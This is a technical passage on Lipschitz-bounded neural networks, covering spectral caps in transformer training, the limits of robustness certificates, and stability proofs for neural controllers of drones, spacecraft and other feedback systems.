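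The group's own method, the spectral soft cap, shrinks large singular values and barely changes small ones. It applies x − αx³ to every singular value x, then x + αx³ to the result, using only matrix multiplications. If the cap is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a step can raise a singular value from 1 to 1.1. With α = 0.159, the soft cap brings 1.1 back to 1 but changes 0.2 only to 0.19998. Spectral normalization would scale both by the same factor.

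In 2,400 training runs on small networks, Muon gave lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. For example, two small CIFAR-10 classifiers both reached about 45 per cent accuracy, one with a bound of 15.2 (Muon with the soft cap) and the other with a bound of 7,619 (AdamW with weight decay). The first also kept its accuracy longer as the adversarial disturbances grew. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60 per cent accuracy.

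### A bound of 10²⁶⁴

The largest models learned to predict the next token of web text from the FineWeb collection. The baseline was a heavily tuned small language model that already trained very fast.

| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | 10 | 21.2 | 14 |
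| LipsFormer, retrained by the group | none | 2 × 10¹²⁹ | 30.1 | 61 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 | 160 |

The last model matched the baseline after training on four times as much text. The group's program estimated norms with only two rounds of power iteration, and the weight norms exceeded their cap by about 10 per cent. A certificate would therefore have to use the norms of the trained weights, not the cap.

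The bound is huge because it multiplies worst cases. The network has 24 shortcuts, so each contributes a factor of 10¹¹ on average. With a cap of 16 on each weight matrix, a block of two matrices could enlarge its input 16 × 16/1.1289 = 227 times, or about tenfold after the weighted average with the shortcut. The limit on the activations therefore grows at almost every step, and attention's Lipschitz bound grows with the square of that limit.

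A bound of 10²⁶⁴ proves that the Lipschitz constant is finite, which the baseline's architecture does not guarantee, but it is too large to certify anything useful. If the highest score exceeds the next by 10, the guaranteed radius is around 10⁻²⁶³, far smaller than the gap of about 10⁻⁷ between 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

It also does not show that the model is fragile. Newhouse and colleagues point to the small activations as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. Small activations are good evidence that the limits on activation size are loose, but weaker evidence about sensitivity, because a function with small outputs can still be steep. The model's true Lipschitz constant is unknown, and the group left tighter methods such as LipSDP for later work.

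The bound also means little without the size of the lead, since rescaling the scores changes both by the same factor. The group did not lower their bounds by rescaling, because they wanted a small bound at every layer. In the model with bound 10, the final scores include a factor of 8, so the earlier layers contribute little to the bound. This model's loss of 5.05 means that it gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 156, against 1 in 27 for the baseline.

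### Certificates and stable training

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilizing training and leave open whether training needs it.

Each training step changes the weights, and later layers can amplify the resulting change in an early layer's output. Limiting the gains of those layers helps stabilize training, even when no one can prove a bound on the whole network tight enough for a useful certificate. In Newhouse's experiments, the modified model without normalization trained stably when its weights were capped but diverged without the cap.

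Developers of large models limit weights for a similar reason. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, using the MuonClip optimizer. MuonClip constrains the query and key weights directly to stop attention scores from exploding. Newhouse's group also hope that small activations will allow training with fewer bits per number, though they have not tested this at larger scales.

### Certificates for text

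A certified radius in Euclidean length has no obvious meaning for text, because a writer changes whole words. A more natural measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If one edit can reduce the top class's lead over the runner-up by at most 0.8, and the lead is 2.5, three edits cannot change the predicted class.

The bounds above do not translate well into this form. In Newhouse's models, every token's starting vector has RMS size at most 1, so a substitution can move it by up to 2. With a Lipschitz bound of 10, the scores could move by up to 20. The norm measures only the largest change to any token, so the bound is the same whether an attacker replaces one word or all of them. An insertion is worse because it shifts every later word, and a position-by-position comparison counts nearly all of them as changed.

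In *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020), Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes compare sequences of different lengths by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one collection of vectors into another. Adding one token to a sequence of 99 then affects only a hundredth of the collection. Their result bounds how attention responds to such changes, but it does not certify a classifier against edits. Many transformers also add position information to each token's vector, and inserting a token changes that information for every token after it.

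## Neural networks inside feedback loops

When a neural network steers a machine, its output changes the machine's state and so affects the network's later inputs, whereas an image classifier processes each image once. In such a feedback loop, a finite Lipschitz constant is no longer enough to guarantee stability, and the threshold of the small-gain theorem applies again.

Let a network f supply the feedback to the leaky accumulator:

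x(k+1) = 0.9 x(k) + f(x(k)).

If f has Lipschitz bound L, each step multiplies the distance between two trajectories by at most 0.9 + L. So if L is below 0.1, which is the small-gain condition 10L < 1, any two trajectories converge to each other wherever they start. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, they all settle at the only x for which x = 10 f(x). The designer doesn't need to know that point in advance, which helps because the biases of a trained network usually move it away from zero.

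A test based only on L can fail to certify a stable loop because it ignores whether f(x) has the opposite sign to x. For example, f(x) = −0.5 tanh x has Lipschitz constant 0.5, five times the limit. But the slope of 0.9x − 0.5 tanh x always lies between 0.4 and 0.9, so the distance between two trajectories falls by at least 10 per cent per step.

The Lipschitz constant also does not specify which states the network reads. Suppose there are two accumulators, and a network with L = 5 reads only the first and acts only on the second. A difference in the first accumulator dies out by itself, and then so does the difference in the second, because the network's output never affects its input. A test that treats f as an arbitrary function of both states fails here, because it must also cover networks that both read and drive the second accumulator.

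### Landing a drone

A drone close to the ground gets extra lift from its own downwash, and this ground effect is hard to model. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network to predict the resulting force from the drone's state and its motor commands. The data came from 350 seconds of flight, most of it at heights between 5 centimetres and 1.5 metres. The controller subtracts the predicted force from the thrust it would otherwise request.

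This creates a loop inside the controller. The right command depends on the predicted force, which depends on the command. The controller solves the equation by repeated substitution, putting the previous command into the network to get the next one. If B is the matrix that turns motor commands into thrust and torques, and the network has Lipschitz bound L, the substitution converges when

‖B⁻¹‖ L < 1.

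For example, if one extra newton of requested thrust changes the predicted force by at most 0.3 newtons, five substitutions reduce the error to about 0.24 per cent of its starting value or less. If the prediction could change by 1.2 newtons, the substitution might diverge. Shi and colleagues enforce L by spectral normalization, which scales the layers' weight matrices so that the product of their spectral norms equals L.

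Their stability theorem uses the same bound again. The controller performs only one substitution per time step, so it always acts on a slightly outdated prediction. They assume that the command changes by at most ρ times the tracking error between steps, which means that the prediction is out of date by at most Lρ times that error. If the controller's feedback strength K exceeds Lρ, the drone's position error shrinks exponentially until it is at most

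ε / (Λ(K − Lρ)),

where ε is the largest error in the predicted force and Λ sets how fast the controller corrects position. With ε = 0.5 newtons, K = 5, Lρ = 1 and Λ = 2, the drone ends within 6 centimetres of its target.

Compared with a conventional nonlinear controller, the learned model reduced the height error on landing from 13 centimetres to zero and cut sideways drift by up to 90 per cent. When the drone flew across a table, the height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres.

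The theorem takes ε as given. Shi and colleagues argue that networks predict well on data similar to their training data, but no one can measure the largest error over all the states the drone might reach. Limiting the network's Lipschitz constant does not limit ε either, because the true force may vary faster than the network can.

### A second estimate of the same force

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the prediction is wrong. It combines a network with an extended state observer, a standard device that infers an unknown force from the difference between the motion a model predicts and the motion sensors measure. The network predicts most of the force immediately, and the observer estimates the rest.

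Combining the network with the observer creates another feedback loop. The observer's error grows when the remaining force changes quickly. That force includes the network's prediction, which changes at most L times as fast as the network's inputs. Those inputs are the drone's motion and its last command, and both respond to the observer's error. Zhang and colleagues prove that the errors end up within a bounded region if the controller and the observer each damp errors faster than this loop adds to them. The loop's contribution is proportional to L or L², so a smaller L allows weaker feedback. They do not report whether the settings used in flight satisfy these conditions.

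A drone landed on flat ground, as in the network's training, and then beside a sloping board that changed the airflow. The table gives the average height error in centimetres over five landings.

| Controller | Flat ground | Beside a slope |
|---|---|---|
| Network without observer (the Neural Lander approach) | 2.49 | 3.74 |
| Observer without network | 1.84 | 0.66 |
| Both, L = 0.2 | 2.73 | 1.69 |
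| Both, L = 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Both, L = 1 | 0.37 | 1.53 |
| Both, L = 2 | 1.43 | 2.59 |

On flat ground, L = 1 was best. At L = 0.2 the network could not fit the force, and the result was worse than with the network alone, although Zhang and colleagues say that their method did best at every L below 2. Beside the slope, L = 0.5 was better than L = 1. Standard deviations reached 2.5 centimetres, so the difference of 0.03 there between L = 0.5 and the plain observer is too small to be meaningful.

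A fast figure of eight close to the ground took the drone much further from the training conditions. Without retraining, the network and observer together had an error of 4.09 centimetres, about the same as a controller that ignored the disturbance (4.08). The network alone had an error of 5.47, and the observer alone 1.91. The Lipschitz bound helped keep the loop stable while the network's predictions were bad, but it did not make them useful. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the network on 30 seconds of such flight, the combined error fell to 0.89.

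### A proven region of stability

In both drone controllers the network only corrects a conventional controller. When a network computes the whole command, a global test often has no chance. Consider

x(k+1) = 1.2 x(k) − 0.5 tanh(x(k)).

The plant is unstable, and the one-neuron controller can push by at most 0.5. From x = 1 the state shrinks to zero, but from x = 3 it grows forever. Any stability proof can therefore cover only a limited region of starting points.

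Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, compute such a region for a linear plant and a feedforward network. They choose an interval around the equilibrium for each first-layer neuron's input, then propagate these intervals through the network, as the local version of LipSDP does. Within each interval, a narrower sector around the equilibrium contains the activation function. For tanh on the interval from −2.4 to 2.4, the sector's lower slope rises from 0 to 0.41 and its upper slope stays at 1.

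An SDP then searches for a matrix P and one weight per neuron such that V(x) = xᵀPx falls at every step as long as all neurons stay within their intervals. (If the equilibrium is not zero, x is the deviation from it.) A second group of matrix inequalities forces the ellipsoid V(x) ≤ 1 to fit inside the region where the first-layer intervals hold. A state inside the ellipsoid therefore keeps the neurons within their intervals, so V falls and the next state is also inside the ellipsoid.

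In the example, the plant and the controller together multiply x by a factor between 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 and 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.41 = 0.995 at each step. Every trajectory that starts between −2.4 and 2.4 therefore converges to zero. Widening the interval lowers the smaller slope, and the proof stops working when that slope reaches 0.4, which happens when the interval extends to ±2.464. This is also the true limit, since at that point the control input exactly cancels the growth. The method is rarely exact with several states, because the true region need not be an ellipsoid and the intervals for later layers are only estimates.

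Yin and colleagues also extend the method to plants that are not linear or not exactly known, by describing the nonlinear or unknown part with integral quadratic constraints. This version allows constraints that link an activation's values at consecutive steps, like the one that improved the analysis of Nesterov's method. They apply their approach to an inverted pendulum and to steering a car with an uncertain actuator.

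The matrix has one row for each plant state and each neuron in the whole network, so the method becomes impractical for large networks.

### From thousands of rows to about a hundred

In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Zichen Wang, Peter Seiler, Geir Dullerud and Bin Hu analyze a feedback loop that contains a linear plant, a neural network and an unknown component described by integral quadratic constraints. They want to prove that any two trajectories converge, and to bound the incremental gain from a disturbance to a chosen output.

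The full SDP adds two matrices. One comes from the plant and contains an unknown P. The other contains the slope inequalities of all neurons, weighted as in LipSDP. If the sum is negative definite, both conclusions follow. For x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − 0.5 tanh(x(k)) with P = 1 and neuron weight λ, leaving out the disturbance, the condition is

[−0.19, −0.45; −0.45, 0.25] + [0, λ; λ, −2λ] < 0.

At λ = 0.45 the off-diagonal entries cancel and the sum is diag(−0.19, −0.65), so all trajectories converge.

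The small-gain test replaces the second matrix with [s, 0; 0, −s], which encodes only the Lipschitz constant of tanh, with a weight s. The diagonal entries of the sum are then s − 0.19 and 0.25 − s, and no s makes both negative. The off-diagonal entries of the new matrix are zero, so they cannot cancel the −0.45, which reflects the sign of the feedback.

Wang's group look for a middle course. They summarize the network by a quadratic inequality that links the change in its input, δv, to the change in its output, δw:

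δvᵀ Y1 δv + 2 δvᵀ Y3 δw + δwᵀ Y2 δw ≤ 0.

The small-gain test corresponds to Y1 = −I, Y2 = I/L² and Y3 = 0. With general matrices, Y1 can weight the states differently, as the two accumulators require, and Y3 can represent the sign. In the tanh example, Y1 = −0.1, Y2 = 0.5 and Y3 = −0.45 are enough for a proof.

Finding the best Y matrices exactly is as hard as the full SDP, so the group alternate between smaller problems:

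1. Choose Y1 and run a fast Lipschitz estimator, such as a variant of ECLipsE, on all layers except the last. Keep the neuron weights that it finds.
2. With these fixed, solve a small SDP for Y2, Y3, P and the weights of the last layer.
3. If the SDP does not produce a proof, fix the new values, improve Y1 and return to step 1.

The matrices in step 2 have one row for each neuron in the last two layers, plus a few for the plant and the unknown component. Their size does not depend on the network's depth, although the estimator in step 1 must still process every layer. After ten rounds without a proof, the program returns "unknown", which does not mean that the loop is unstable.

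The group compared the tests on two artificial plants, using networks with 50 neurons in each layer. The table gives the smallest gain bound proved with each test, using the best Lipschitz estimator in each case. The second column gives the number of rows in the largest matrix for the one-state plant.

| Test | Rows, 100 layers | One state, 20 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers | Five states, 20 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
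|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SDP | 5,004 | 6.48 | out of memory | out of memory | 7.76 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Small-gain | 54 | 7.40 | 7.35 | 7.61 | 9.82 | 9.72 | 10.29 |
| Reduced condition | 104 | 6.51 | 6.49 | 6.92 | 7.91 | 7.98 | 7.72 |

On a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, the full SDP worked up to 60 layers and failed at 80. At the depths where it worked, the reduced condition gave bounds within about 3 per cent of the full SDP's, while the small-gain bounds were up to 32 per cent higher. Each depth uses a different network, so the bound at 5,000 layers can be lower than the bound at a smaller depth.

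The group reports that the reduced condition takes about as long to check as the small-gain test on networks with 20 neurons per layer and up to 120 layers. These times cover one run at the final gain level and exclude the search for that level. The choice of estimator matters more for very deep networks. At 5,000 layers, the standard ECLipsE needed more than an hour, and the tightest estimator ran out of memory.

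Their physical example is a 12-kilogram spacecraft docking with another. A conventional controller and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons set the thrust, and the strength of each thruster is uncertain by 5 per cent. The full SDP gives an upper bound of 1.15 on the gain from a thrust disturbance to the spacecraft's position and velocity, compared with 1.23 from the reduced condition and 1.79 from the small-gain test. The full SDP can still handle a network of this size, so it is the better choice here. The reduced condition is useful for networks with thousands of neurons. The drones above use smaller networks, such as the one in Neural-ESO, which has 55 hidden neurons.

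Trajectories can converge to one another without settling to a constant value. Wang's group give the example x(k+1) = (0.5 + β(k)) x(k) + b, where β alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. For b = 1, all trajectories converge to one another but end up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. The accumulator loop at the start of this section cannot do this because its equations do not change with time.

### Proof during design

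The tests above check an existing controller, whereas *Parametrizations of All Stable Closed-loop Responses* (Galimberti, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) describes a form of controller that keeps the loop stable whatever values training gives its parameters. For a plant that is already stable, the controller runs a model of the plant, subtracts the model's output from the measurement, and passes the difference to a network with finite gain. If the model is exact, the difference depends only on outside disturbances, not on the controller's commands, so there is no feedback loop around the network.

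For the accumulator x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) + w(k), the controller can compute x(k) − 0.9x(k−1) − u(k−1), which equals w(k−1). Even if the network multiplies this by up to 1,000, the loop is stable, and x is at most 10,010 times as large as w. If the model is inexact, the network's gain must again be below a threshold for the small-gain theorem to guarantee stability. For example, if the true coefficient is 0.901, the difference also contains 0.001x(k−1), the plant's gain is 10.1, and the threshold is 99.

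Galimberti and colleagues prove that, for stable plants, every controller that preserves stability has this form, so in principle the restriction rules out no useful controller. They use Lipschitz-bounded networks and recurrent equilibrium networks as examples of components that training can adjust freely. In their simulations, robots that already drive stably to a target learn to avoid obstacles and one another without losing that stability.

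Wei and colleagues train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, both as Lipschitz-bounded networks. The disturbance may be any signal within a known bound that depends on the state. Outside a small ball around the target, V must fall even under the worst disturbance. Training starts from the solution of a linear-quadratic problem and enforces this condition at sampled points, so the group still has to prove it for the points in between.

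Wei and colleagues divide the state space into cells, bound the rate of change of V over each cell from its value at the centre, and split any cell where the bound fails. The Lipschitz design gives explicit limits on the second and third derivatives of V, which allow larger cells. Suppose the rate at the centre is −0.1, its slope there is 0.1, and its slope and curvature never exceed 10. The proof covers a radius of 0.01 if it uses only the limit on slope, and 0.13 if it uses the actual slope and the limit on curvature. With four states, the larger radius reduces the number of cells by a factor of about 30,000. They tested the method in simulation on six systems, including a cart with a pole and a quadrotor moving in a plane.

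### Learning against an opponent

H-infinity control also led to a method without such proofs. For a linear plant, one can solve the game against the disturbance with a Riccati equation. In reinforcement learning, a program instead improves a controller by trial and error, using a numerical reward.

Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya combined H-infinity control with reinforcement learning in *Robust reinforcement learning* (2005). They trained a controller against a disturbance that was also learned. Lerrel Pinto and others did the same with deep networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

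Such training cannot certify the worst case, because it measures only the damage done by the disturbance the opponent has learned. In the example below, the scalar plant x' = x + w + u starts from x = 1 with disturbance w = ℓx, and the opponent's payoff is the energy of x and u minus twice the energy of w. The table compares the average-cost controller with the H-infinity controller for g = √2 as the opponent learns larger values of ℓ.

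| Disturbance learned so far | Payoff against u = −2.41x | Payoff against u = −4.45x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 3.01 |
| 0.3x | 2.98 | 3.27 |
| 1.0x | 5.83 | 3.84 |
| 1.4x | 102 | 4.12 |

The average-cost controller's worst-case payoff has no limit, whereas the H-infinity controller's never exceeds 4.45. The average-cost controller still looks better against an opponent that has only reached 0.3x. Training a stronger opponent raises the values in the first column and exposes the weakness, but no finite amount of training can rule out a worse disturbance.

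With neural networks, both players learn by gradual adjustment, and each adjustment changes the other's problem, so they may never reach the equilibrium at which the controller is best against its worst opponent. A designer who wants a guarantee has to analyse the finished controller separately. For a linear controller, bisection gives the H-infinity norm. For a network, the quadratic-constraint tests may give a bound if the plant is close enough to linear and the network is small enough.
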